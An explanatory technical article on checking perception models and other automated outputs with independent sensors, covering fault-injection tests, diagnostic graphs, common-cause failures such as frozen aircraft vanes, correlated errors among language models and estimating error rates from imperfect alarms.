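| Three alarms in the last five checks | 2.5 minutes | 94% |

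Requiring three alarms in a row removes nearly all the false alarms, but a single check without an alarm restarts the count, so real errors can take longer to detect. Requiring three alarms in five checks allows an occasional check without one, but lets through more false alarms. Either rule needs at least two more checks after the first alarm. Two checks take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

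Successive checks are rarely independent. Spray from a lorry may disturb the lidar for several seconds, so readings a tenth of a second apart contain much the same error. Persistence therefore removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests, and engineers need recordings from real driving to measure how many remain.

### How well a lidar monitor detects planted errors

Buerkle and colleagues tested their monitor by *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing errors and counting how many the monitor detects. They took a correct list of objects from a driving simulator, changed some positions or speeds, and gave the monitor the altered list along with simulated lidar readings. The two simulated scenes were a residential street with pedestrians crossing at random and a city intersection with pedestrians and vehicles. The team also added position errors to nuScenes, a public dataset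 with real lidar recordings.

The monitor is meant to detect position errors of about 1 metre, which can put a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement, and speed errors of about 3 m/s, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. Lidar points show positions but not speeds, so a second part of the monitor checks each object's movement. It uses the reported speed and heading to predict where the object should be at the next update. If the reported position differs from this prediction by more than the sum of their error margins, the monitor raises an alarm. This resembles the residual check, except that both values come from the system under test. The monitor also rejects impossible movements, such as an acceleration above 7 m/s². For example, a jump of 3 m/s in a pedestrian's reported speed within a tenth of a second implies an acceleration of 30 m/s².

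The two parts detect different errors. With half-metre cells, the smallest errors that they detected reliably were:

| Planted error | Lidar check | Movement check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position error | 0.7 m | Not detected |
| Brief, occasional position error | About 0.7 m | 0.4 m |
| Constant speed error | Not detected | 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | Not detected | 2 m/s |

The movement check can't detect that an object is always placed a metre too far away, because its path still looks normal. A constant speed error of 4 m/s would pass both checks, although it exceeds the 3 m/s that the researchers considered dangerous. Smaller cells improved the lidar check. With cells 0.2 metres wide, it reliably detected constant position errors of 0.4 metres or more.

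At the intersection and in the real recordings, the lidar check's detection rate levelled off at around 90%, even for large position errors. The missed errors mostly involved objects blocked from the lidar's view. Buerkle and colleagues expect a higher rate in a real car, because its object list would come from its sensors and contain fewer hidden objects. This would raise the rate by leaving hidden objects out of the count, but the lidar still couldn't check them.

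The lidar check raised no false alarms until the researchers added position noise of more than about 0.3 metres. The movement check's false alarm rate stayed below 0.5%. If that rate applies to each object at each update, a car checking 30 objects ten times a second could still get up to 1.5 false alarms a second, so it would also need a persistence rule.

The main position tests moved objects away from the car. Errors that move an object closer are harder to detect, because the predicted object's enlarged outline may still cover the real object's edge. Buerkle and colleagues consider such errors less dangerous, since the car will drive more cautiously, but these errors can make it brake without reason. The study didn't measure how well this version detects ghosts and completely missed objects, which the team had examined in earlier work. Planted errors occur regardless of conditions, but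 a real model may make most of its errors in weather that also affects the lidar.

### A camera that confirms a radar's detections

Some systems use a camera to check another sensor's detections. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and relative speed, but some of its detections come from stray echoes. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a golf cart system that uses a camera to decide whether a radar detection is a real obstacle.

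The radar searches the area up to 25 metres ahead. The system accepts a detection only after it appears in three consecutive radar updates, which removes most stray echoes. It then calculates where the object should appear in the camera image and cuts out that patch. A standard program marks the edges in the patch, where the brightness changes sharply. If edges make up at least 2.5% of the pixels, the system treats the obstacle as confirmed. The cart brakes if a confirmed obstacle is between 3 and 25 metres away and the time to a collision, minus one second, is under 2.5 seconds.

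The method uses no neural network, and finding the edges in one patch takes an average of 0.12 milliseconds. It needs little computation because the radar has already located the object, so the camera check only has to make a yes-or-no decision about a small part of the image.

To measure its accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 317 patches by hand:

| Result | Threshold of 2.5% | Threshold of 8% |
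|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles confirmed, out of 159 | 158 | 130 |
| Other patches wrongly confirmed, out of 158 | 80 | 24 |

Akula and colleagues report the 158 confirmed obstacles as a recall of 0.994, and they report an AUC of 0.898. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patch with an obstacle has a higher share of edge pixels than a randomly chosen patch without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

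The recall measures how well the system finds obstacles, not how well the camera detects the radar's mistakes. The radar wrongly detected obstacles in 158 patches, and the camera check rejected 78 of these detections (49%). It also rejected one correct detection in 159. Raising the threshold to 8% would increase the share of wrong detections rejected to 85%, but the check would also reject 18% of the real obstacles. For emergency braking, the researchers preferred the lower threshold.

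Lighting also makes a large difference. In the evening, street lamps and reflections added edges to empty patches, and only 27% of the confirmed patches contained an obstacle. The researchers chose the patches to cover a wide range of edge densities, so these percentages may not match those in ordinary driving.

The complete system braked in all 33 staged sessions with a threat, such as a pedestrian, bicycle or cardboard box. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about 9%. The system also braked in all three sessions without a threat, most of which had objects beside the cart's path. Akula and colleagues expect a higher edge threshold to reduce such false braking. It may not help much, because these objects were real, and a camera can confirm that an object exists without showing that the cart will hit it. The cart braked in 29 of 33 sessions of ordinary driving, and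 a manual review found a real obstacle in its path each time.

The camera in this design can reject a radar detection but can't add one the radar missed. If the radar misses a pedestrian, the system doesn't cut out an image patch, so the camera check never runs. Searching the whole image could find the pedestrian but would need a more powerful program.

### Working out which source is wrong

When two sources disagree, at least one is probably wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A third source can help. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a general method based on *diagnostic graphs*. A diagnostic graph lists everything that could be wrong and connects each possible fault to the comparisons it could affect. A program then looks for the set of faults that best explains the results of those comparisons.

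In one of their examples, a car has a lidar-based detector, a camera-based detector and a fusion program that combines the two object lists into a third. The monitor compares the lidar list with the camera list, and the camera list with the fused list. Suppose each comparison shows a difference whenever at least one of its two lists is wrong. If at most one component is faulty, every pattern has a single explanation:

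| Faulty component | Lidar and camera lists | Camera and fused lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree |
| Lidar detector | Differ | Agree |
| Camera detector | Differ | Differ |
| Fusion program | Agree | Differ |

If at most one component is faulty and both comparisons show a difference, the camera detector must be at fault. If more than one can be faulty, there are four other explanations: the lidar detector and the fusion program, the camera detector with either of them, or all three. The program can search for the smallest set of faults that fits the results, which here is the camera detector alone.

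The smallest set isn't always the right one, so the researchers also use probabilities. Suppose the camera detector is wrong 5% of the time, the lidar detector 1% and the fusion program 2%, and their faults are independent. The chance that only the camera detector is wrong is

0.05 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0485,

while the chance that only the other two are wrong is

0.95 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00019.

A fault in the camera detector alone is therefore about 250 times as likely. If the camera detector were wrong much less often than the others, the same calculation could make a different explanation more likely. The full method also includes the chance that a comparison misses a real fault or shows a difference when there is none.

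The example assumes that the fusion program can produce a correct list from a wrong one, an assumption that often fails in practice. Suppose the camera detector misses a cyclist and the fusion program relies on the camera, so the fused list also omits the cyclist. The camera and fused lists then agree, the lidar and camera lists differ, and the table wrongly identifies the lidar detector as the one that failed. A separate radar would be a better third source because its readings don't depend on the camera.

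Antonante and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They compared the object lists from radar, lidar, camera and fusion in six pairs. For each pair, they checked whether both lists had the same number of objects in the area both sources could cover, whether matching objects were more than 2.5 metres apart, and whether matching objects had different categories. The scenes included an overturned truck, a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. The simulator recorded the true positions, so the researchers knew which component was wrong at each moment.

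The final test used a held-out tenth of the 1,650 sets of results. The probabilistic method correctly judged whether a possible fault was present or absent 93.3% of the time. Suspecting both sources whenever they disagreed was 84.9% accurate, while always suspecting the source that engineers consider less reliable was 92.4% accurate, so the method's advantage over a fixed ranking was small. High accuracy is easier to reach here because most possible faults are absent at any moment. The probabilistic method found 67% of the faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

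The simple rules were better at the more basic task of deciding whether anything was wrong. They were right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes attributes a disagreement to a false alarm. A diagnosis may be unnecessary if the car only needs to slow down when something is wrong. It is more useful for choosing which sensor to trust or which component to repair.

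Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults such a graph can identify with certainty. If a comparison always reveals a fault in either source, the graph for Apollo can identify up to five. The number falls to three if a comparison may miss a fault when everything it checks is wrong, as when two detectors make the same mistake. If a comparison may miss any fault, there is no guarantee. Real comparisons usually can miss any fault, so engineers have to rely on measured error rates.

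Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that they are right, as another scene shows. A deer crosses the road, and the camera detector misses it. The radar detects the deer, so the comparison shows a difference and the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. This is well before the car would need to brake, since it is travelling at 8.43 m/s and can stop in 1.4 seconds. But as the car approaches, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's, and the lidar detector misses it too. For a few metres no source detects the deer, so all the comparisons agree and the alarm stops. It returns when the deer comes back into the radar's view.

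In ten runs of this scene at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. A car that resumed its speed whenever the alarm stopped could still hit the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better comparison could take into account that an object probably still exists after it leaves a sensor's view. When they linked results from two successive moments, overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 93.3% to 93.6%.

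### Finding objects that people failed to label

Human labels can be wrong too, although developers often treat them as the truth when they train a detector or measure its errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) applies a presence check to these labels. The paper's program, Fixy, looks for objects that a lidar-based model detected in a recording but the labellers did not label.

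Each difference could be a missing label or a ghost. Fixy tries to tell them apart by examining the object's whole *track*, the series of detections that belong to it over time. From existing labels, the program learns which sizes and speeds are common for each type of object. It then gives a new track a score, the average logarithm of the probabilities of its values. Kang and colleagues give the example of a truck that the model detected at two successive moments. Its volumes have scores of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed has a score of 0.21:

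(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3 = −1.17.

A ghost whose size changes wildly from one moment to the next would score lower. Fixy ranks the tracks, and a person checks those at the top. Developers only have to name the properties to measure, whereas earlier programs of this kind, called *model assertions*, required them to write a rule for each type of error.

The researchers searched a 15-second recording thoroughly and found 24 objects without labels. Fixy had ranked 18 of them (75%) among its top ten candidates for each type of object. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, 69% of the top ten candidates were objects that really lacked labels. With hand-written assertions, the share was 32% when the researchers ordered the candidates randomly and 39% when they ranked them by the model's confidence. They found missing labels in 32 of the 46 Lyft recordings they examined, even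 though a leading labelling company had checked the data.

Kang and colleagues measured the 75% on a single recording, so it may not hold elsewhere. Fixy also can't find an object that both the labellers and the model missed. It checks stored data and doesn't warn a moving car, but the label errors it looks for can distort a live monitor's measured error rates. If the labels omit a motorcycle that a sensor correctly detects, the monitor's correct alarm will count as a false one. In one of the researchers' recordings, a motorcycle close to the car appeared for less than a second, and both the labellers and the first internal audit missed it.

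Fixy can find a model's mistakes without human labels when its ranking is reversed to put unlikely tracks first. In five Lyft recordings, 82% of its top ten candidates were real errors, compared with 42% for a method that selects detections with model confidence near a threshold. Some of the errors had a confidence as high as 95%, so checking only for low confidence would have missed them.

### Using a better sensor to predict failures

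An accurate sensor may be too expensive to install on every vehicle, but if it is available some of the time, it can still help the vehicles without it. Its disagreements with a model show the conditions under which the model fails, and a second model, called a *failure predictor*, can learn to recognise those conditions. Aslam and colleagues, drawing on a survey of monitoring for robots, describe predicting the quality of a model's output from past failures and successes as one of three main research directions.

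Suppose a company has 50 delivery robots that use a model to estimate distances from camera images, and two of them also carry lidar. For a month, the company records every image from these two robots, along with the model's distance estimate and the lidar measurement. A residual check labels each estimate as acceptable or wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The company then trains the failure predictor to estimate, from the image alone, how likely the distance model is to be wrong.

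The limit for these labels should be chosen carefully. Suppose 6,000 of 200,000 estimates are seriously wrong. A residual check at the 95% limit would also mark about 9,700 of the 194,000 acceptable estimates as wrong, so the predictor would learn mostly from false examples. At the 99.9% limit, 10.83, the check would mark only about 190 acceptable estimates as wrong. It would also miss some smaller errors, but the remaining examples would be much more reliable.

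The company tests the predictor on streets that were absent from its training data. Suppose it flags 10% of the images there, and these account for 70% of the wrong estimates. If 3% of all estimates are wrong, the error rate is 21% among the flagged images and 1% among the others. The 48 robots without lidar can then slow down when the predictor flags an image. The predictor can warn before the robot touches anything, unlike a pressure sensor in a door.

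Antonante and colleagues trained their monitor in a similar way in a simulator. They used the simulator's record of the true scene as a perfect sensor, and learned from part of the data how the comparison results relate to the real faults. Once trained, the monitor needs only the comparisons. Recordings from real streets don't include a perfect record of the scene, so any error in the better sensor becomes an error in the training labels.

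A failure predictor also lacks the independence that made the sensor useful. On the 48 robots, it receives the same image as the distance model. It can learn that foggy images lead to errors, but if a mirror makes an empty space appear to continue, the image may contain nothing unusual for either model to detect. The predictor can also learn only from the kinds of failure that the two lidar robots encountered. If a company uses those two robots only in the city centre, the predictor will learn little about errors on unlit country roads.

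The predictor also becomes outdated. If the company retrains the distance model to cope with fog, the model's errors will occur in other conditions, and the old predictor will keep slowing the robots down in fog. The company can run the new model on stored images and compare its estimates with the stored lidar measurements. This avoids another month of driving as long as the streets and the cameras haven't changed.

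## When the checking sensor is wrong or fails together with the model

When a model and a sensor disagree, the sensor may be the one that is wrong, and when they agree, both may be wrong. The pressure sensor in a train door, for example, can mislead the railway in four ways:

| Problem | Example in the train door | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is faulty | A broken wire makes it report zero force all the time | A self-test before each trip |
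| It is biased for some cases | It responds to an adult's arm but not to a small child's | Separate tests for each group of passengers |
| It measures something slightly different | It measures force, and a trapped coat strap exerts almost none | Trials with straps, bags and leads |
| It fails under the same condition as the model | Severe cold fogs the camera and stiffens the door's rubber edge | Testing both in the cold at the same time |

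The common cause in the last row is particularly dangerous, because the sensor then fails on the very occasions when the railway needs it.

### Faulty readings and mismatched measurements

A sensor that sends wrong values in the usual format is harder to notice than one that stops transmitting. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes such a fault in *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure*. In October 2008, one of the three units that supply air data on an Airbus A330 sent wrong values without marking them as invalid. They included spikes in the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The bureau counts three cases of this fault, all on A330s. According to its page *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the remedy is new software that compares the three angle readings and checks each one for unusual oscillation. If it finds a problem, it ignores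 that unit for the rest of the flight.

Such a check catches spikes but can miss a stuck sensor. If a thermometer in a cold store sticks at −20 °C, its readings stay correct until the cooling fails.

A working sensor can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a lidar reading is a tenth of a second older than the camera image, and the gap to the car ahead is closing at 20 m/s. The two distances will differ by 2 metres, which could trigger a residual check even though each was correct when measured. On aircraft, a sensor's location can cause a similar problem. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) quotes the French accident report, which explains that the fuselage disturbs the air around it. A vane on its side therefore measures a local angle, which needs correcting to give the angle for the whole aircraft. Waiting for repeated alarms doesn't remove these errors, because they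 persist. Engineers have to align the measurement times and convert the readings to the same quantity before comparing them.

### A sensor that is less accurate for some patients

A *pulse oximeter* is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the arterial blood carries. It works continuously and painlessly, whereas the more accurate test needs blood from an artery. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared the two methods in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found that oximeters overstated blood oxygen, and so missed dangerously low levels, more often in Black patients than in white patients. Al-Faruque (2025) writes in *Pulse Oximeters* that evidence of such differences existed before the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew wide attention to them.

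This bias distorts any check that relies on an oximeter. Suppose a hospital uses a model to identify patients with low blood oxygen and checks the model's predictions against later oximeter readings. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 patients whose oxygen really is low. The oximeter gives falsely normal readings for 100 patients in group A and 300 in group B. The model uses an earlier oximeter reading as an input, so it misses all of these patients. It also misses 10% of the others.

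| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients with falsely normal readings | 100 | 300 |
| Other missed patients | 90 | 70 |
| All missed patients | 190 | 370 |
| Missed patients whom the oximeter reveals | 90 | 70 |

The model misses almost twice as many patients in group B as in the other group, yet it appears to work better for group B when checked against the oximeter. Removing the oximeter reading from the model's inputs would stop a wrong reading from affecting both the model and the check, but the check would still find a smaller share of the model's mistakes in group B. The hospital would need arterial blood tests from an audit sample of both groups to see the difference between them.

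The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the accuracy of oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends that manufacturers test more people, cover a wide range of skin tones, and record skin tone both by eye and by calculating it from measurements. A device that performs comparably across skin tones should have a prominent label stating this. The recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA's website still marked them as a draft in April 2026. They also don't apply to oximeters sold for general wellness or sport, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

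### The arithmetic of common causes

A *channel* is a sensor or model together with the software that interprets it. If a system fails only when channels A and B both miss something, the rate of such failures is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses),

where the last term is B's miss rate on the cases that A has missed. Suppose each channel misses 1 case in 1,000. If they fail independently, B also misses 1 in 1,000 of A's misses, so both miss 1 case in a million. But if B misses a tenth of the cases that A misses, both miss 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. Testing each channel separately won't reveal the difference, because B still misses 1 in 1,000 overall.

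Channels can fail together even if neither affects the other, because the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of obstacles in fog and 0.05% in clear air, and 1% of obstacles appear in fog. Each sensor then misses about 1 in 1,000 obstacles overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss 0.25% of the obstacles in fog. Overall, both miss about 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times as many as if their misses were independent across all weather. Almost all of these shared misses happen in fog, so improving either sensor in clear air would hardly reduce them.

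### Frozen sensors that agreed

Identical sensors are especially likely to fail together. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, took off from Perpignan, France, to check the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner. The A320 has three vanes that measure the angle of attack. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts the accident from the report by France's investigation bureau, the BEA. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering the vanes, and water got into at least two of them. The water froze during the flight, and vanes 1 and 2 stuck at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. According to the BEA findings that Albright quotes, the monitoring system didn't warn the crew. The two vanes had stuck at almost the same moment and at nearly the same angle.

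The pilots then tested the automatic protection that keeps the angle of attack below the point where the wings lose lift. They were at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000 for the test. They let the speed fall and waited for the protection to act, but it never did, because the readings from the frozen vanes stayed near 4 degrees. At 99 knots a stall warning sounded. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two of the BEA's investigators, explains that this warning showed that the third vane was working. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail's stabiliser fully to the nose-up position, and he lost control. The recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first warning, and all seven people on board died. The BEA attributed the accident to the improvised test as well as the blocked vanes, and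 noted that the crew had no training for such a flight.

The aircraft also had a check that didn't depend on comparing the vanes. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The results differed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The message didn't indicate that the vanes were at fault, so a pilot who read it might not have suspected them.

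On flight 888T, the working vane still produced a warning. On an Airbus A321 flight from Bilbao in 2014, the flight computer rejected the working vane's data because the other two vanes gave similar values, which its program treated as correct. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reports that 109 people were on board. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* describes how the two vanes gave a false reading of 4.5 degrees when the limit at that speed was 4.2, so the protection pushed the nose down. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the pilots could fly level only if they kept holding the stick back, until they turned off one of the air data units and the protection stopped. A directive on the US Department of Transportation's website requires control computers that are better at detecting blocked vanes, including several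 at once.

Majority voting is reliable only if a single failure is more likely than two matching ones. Suppose the third vane fails alone on 1 flight in 10,000, and ice blocks the other two at similar angles on 1 in a million. When the third vane disagrees with the others, it is the faulty one about 99% of the time. But after a careless rinse, the chance of ice blocking the other two at similar angles might be 1 in 100, and a vote against the third vane would be wrong about 99% of the time. The readings look the same in both cases, so the software can't use them to determine which odds apply.

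### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers can try to avoid shared causes of failure by using different designs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Some researchers also proposed using agreement between two versions as a test oracle, so that nobody would have to work out the right output by hand. Both uses require that the versions rarely make the same mistake.

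In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

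The versions were very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, more than one version would have failed on about 127 of the million tests, but this happened on 1,255. The difference is even larger for three or more versions:

| Versions that failed on the same test | Tests expected if independent | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
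| Two or more | About 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on every one of those 323.

Some programmers made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees, not only when the angle is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

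Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the program was small, that the students in the experiment had worked casually and tested too little, and that stricter methods would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment with six versions found 82 faults before acceptance testing, with only one identical pair.

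Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA experiment hadn't tested for that. They also pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that published failure rates. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of the critics had taken part in it. This is Knight and Leveson's own account of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports their position. A better process might still reduce shared failures, though nobody in the dispute had shown by how much.

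In the experiment, voting still reduced the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been over 600-fold, so an engineer who assumed independence would have thought the system far safer than it was.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that testing can't establish independence for the most critical systems either. A common target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so no test programme could observe enough operation to confirm that two versions almost never fail together.

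### Different AI models, the same wrong answers

Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. Many developers also ask several models the same question and trust the majority answer. Recent measurements suggest that the models' mistakes overlap a great deal.

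One way to measure whether two models fail together is to count how often they choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong would match a third of the time if they had guessed at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly for models that share a developer or basic design. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models.

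Two models may give the same wrong answer only because it is a common mistake among models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for each pair of models. The researchers count the pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, and compare that count with the number expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models agree on a wrong answer to that question. Agreement above that level suggests that the two models have something more in common.

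Models that answered questions about Colombian law wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model, which was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

Disagreement could still help detect errors in this case. The best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6%, so at least one other model was right on about five out of six of the best model's mistakes. An alarm that fired whenever any model gave a different answer from the best one would catch all of these mistakes, but it would also fire on many correct answers, because the weaker models would often get those questions wrong.

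Averaging forecasts has the same limitation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size s, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the typical error of their average is

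s × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

Averaging three forecasters reduces the error by 32% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% at 0.77. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures may not hold for newer models.

Shared errors also affect model judges, which, as described earlier, tend to undervalue corrections that they couldn't have made themselves.

### When a different sensor is worth more than a second model

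A second channel's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a check. What counts is how often it misses the cases that the first channel has already missed. Suppose a camera model misses 1% of obstacles, and a company is considering two possible checks:

| Second channel | Misses among all obstacles | Misses among those the camera model missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another camera model | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
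| Radar | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

The radar misses ten times as many obstacles overall as the second camera model, but combining the first model with radar leaves only a sixth as many missed obstacles as combining the two camera models. The second model receives the same dark image and was probably trained on similar examples, so it tends to miss the same obstacles. A different kind of sensor is therefore usually the better check when the first model's errors come from information lost to darkness or glare, or from unusual cases that other models also get wrong.

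The radar's advantage disappears if it misses more than 60% of the obstacles that the camera model misses, for example because most of them are pedestrians, who reflect radio waves weakly. The radar may also raise more false alarms. If both sensors detect an object but the model mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, another model may help more than a sensor that detects only shape and distance.

For many tasks, such as answering questions about Colombian law, there is nothing physical for a sensor to measure. The closest equivalent to a sensor is the text of the law itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding (tying answers to source documents) or better individual models, rather than a vote among models. A second model can still catch occasional slips at little cost.

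To choose between two checks, engineers can collect cases where the first model was wrong and run both checks on them. If a check misses 10 of 100 such cases, its true miss rate is roughly 5% to 18%. That range is too wide to support a claim of one joint miss in a million, but narrow enough to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 60% one.

### Deliberate interference

The arithmetic so far assumes that failures occur by chance. An attacker can choose when and where to cause them, so a low average rate of joint failures offers little protection. A cross-check may detect an attack on one sensor, because that sensor will usually disagree with the others, but an attacker who can affect several sensors may make them agree on a false result. An attacker who only wants to stop a vehicle may need to affect just one, because the disagreement can trigger the brakes.

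Having two sensors doesn't guarantee protection, even when an attacker affects only one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine camera and radar data to detect objects or estimate distances. They simulated eight kinds of camera interference and three kinds of radar interference on recordings from nuScenes. Moderate camera interference made the programs much less accurate at both tasks, even though the radar data were intact. Radar interference had smaller effects, especially on object detection.

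Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the programs depend heavily on the detailed camera images and filter or give less weight to the sparse radar data. If so, the small effect of radar interference doesn't mean that the programs would be safe without a camera. Merging the sensor data early can also hide disagreements that a separate cross-check would preserve. They recommend checking the sensors against each other, estimating each one's current reliability, and planning a safe response for when one becomes badly degraded. They didn't test interference with both sensors at once, and they used recorded data instead of moving cars, so the results don't show how often a real vehicle would crash.

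### A checklist for independence

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers systematically look for common failures and change their designs to remove them, instead of relying on different designs to fail differently by chance. An engineer can do the same for a model and its checking sensor by looking for what they share. Few pairs will be fully independent, but a shared part may be acceptable if the system can detect its failure and respond safely, for instance by stopping the train when the power fails.

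| Possible common cause | Question to ask | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Does one fuse, battery or cable supply both? | Cut each supply in turn and see what still works |
| Clock | Do both take their time from one source? | Shift one clock and see whether the system detects it |
| Calibration | Did engineers adjust one against the other, or both against the same faulty reference? | Compare each with a separate reference |
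| Mounting | Could one knock, leak, patch of dirt or careless wash affect both? | Move or cover the shared mounting area |
| Weather | Do fog, ice, heat, glare or spray make both worse? | Count joint misses separately for each condition |
| Training data | Did both learn from the same examples, or one from the other's output? | Test both on cases that neither dataset contains |
| Software | Do both use the same model, library, update or fusion program? | Put a fault into the shared part and see whether both outputs change |
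| Who can alter the reading | Could one person, account or outside attacker change both? | List everyone with physical or network access, including maintenance staff |

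## Measuring a signal's error rates and deciding when to act

Suppose a parcel company photographs every label and uses a model to match the parcel to its shipping record, which contains the destination. A scale on the conveyor belt then weighs the parcel, and the system raises an alarm if the weight differs from the one declared in that record, because the model may have picked the wrong record. This check misses many mistakes because different parcels can weigh the same, and it raises false alarms when senders declare the wrong weight.

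Of 100,000 parcels, the model matches 1,000 (1%) to the wrong record. The scale has a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2%:

| | Wrong match | Right match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 1,980 | 2,380 |
| No alarm | 600 | 97,020 | 97,620 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The alarm precision is 400/2,380, or about 17%. The scale flags only one in fifty correctly matched parcels, but correct matches outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so about five out of six alarms are false. An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability that a match is wrong from 1% to 17%, while the absence of one lowers it to 0.6%.

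Precision depends on how common errors are. With the same scale, precision would be 69% if the model were wrong on 10% of parcels, and 2% if it were wrong on 0.1%. If the company improves its model, a larger share of alarms will be false, and staff may conclude that the scale has become worse.

### Estimating the error rate from the alarms

The company can count its alarms, but it doesn't know how many matches are wrong. If it knows the scale's detection rate D and specificity S (one minus the false alarm rate), it can work out the error rate p from the share a of parcels that trigger an alarm. Alarms come from wrong matches that the scale detects and right matches that it wrongly flags:

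a = pD + (1 − p)(1 − S).

Solving for p gives

p = (a + S − 1)/(D + S − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. For the parcels, it returns the true error rate:

p = (0.0238 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0038/0.38 = 1%.

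Now suppose the company believes the specificity is 98.5% when it is actually 98%. The estimate becomes 0.0088/0.385, or 2.3%, more than twice the true rate. If it believes the specificity is 97.5%, the estimate is −0.3%, which is impossible.

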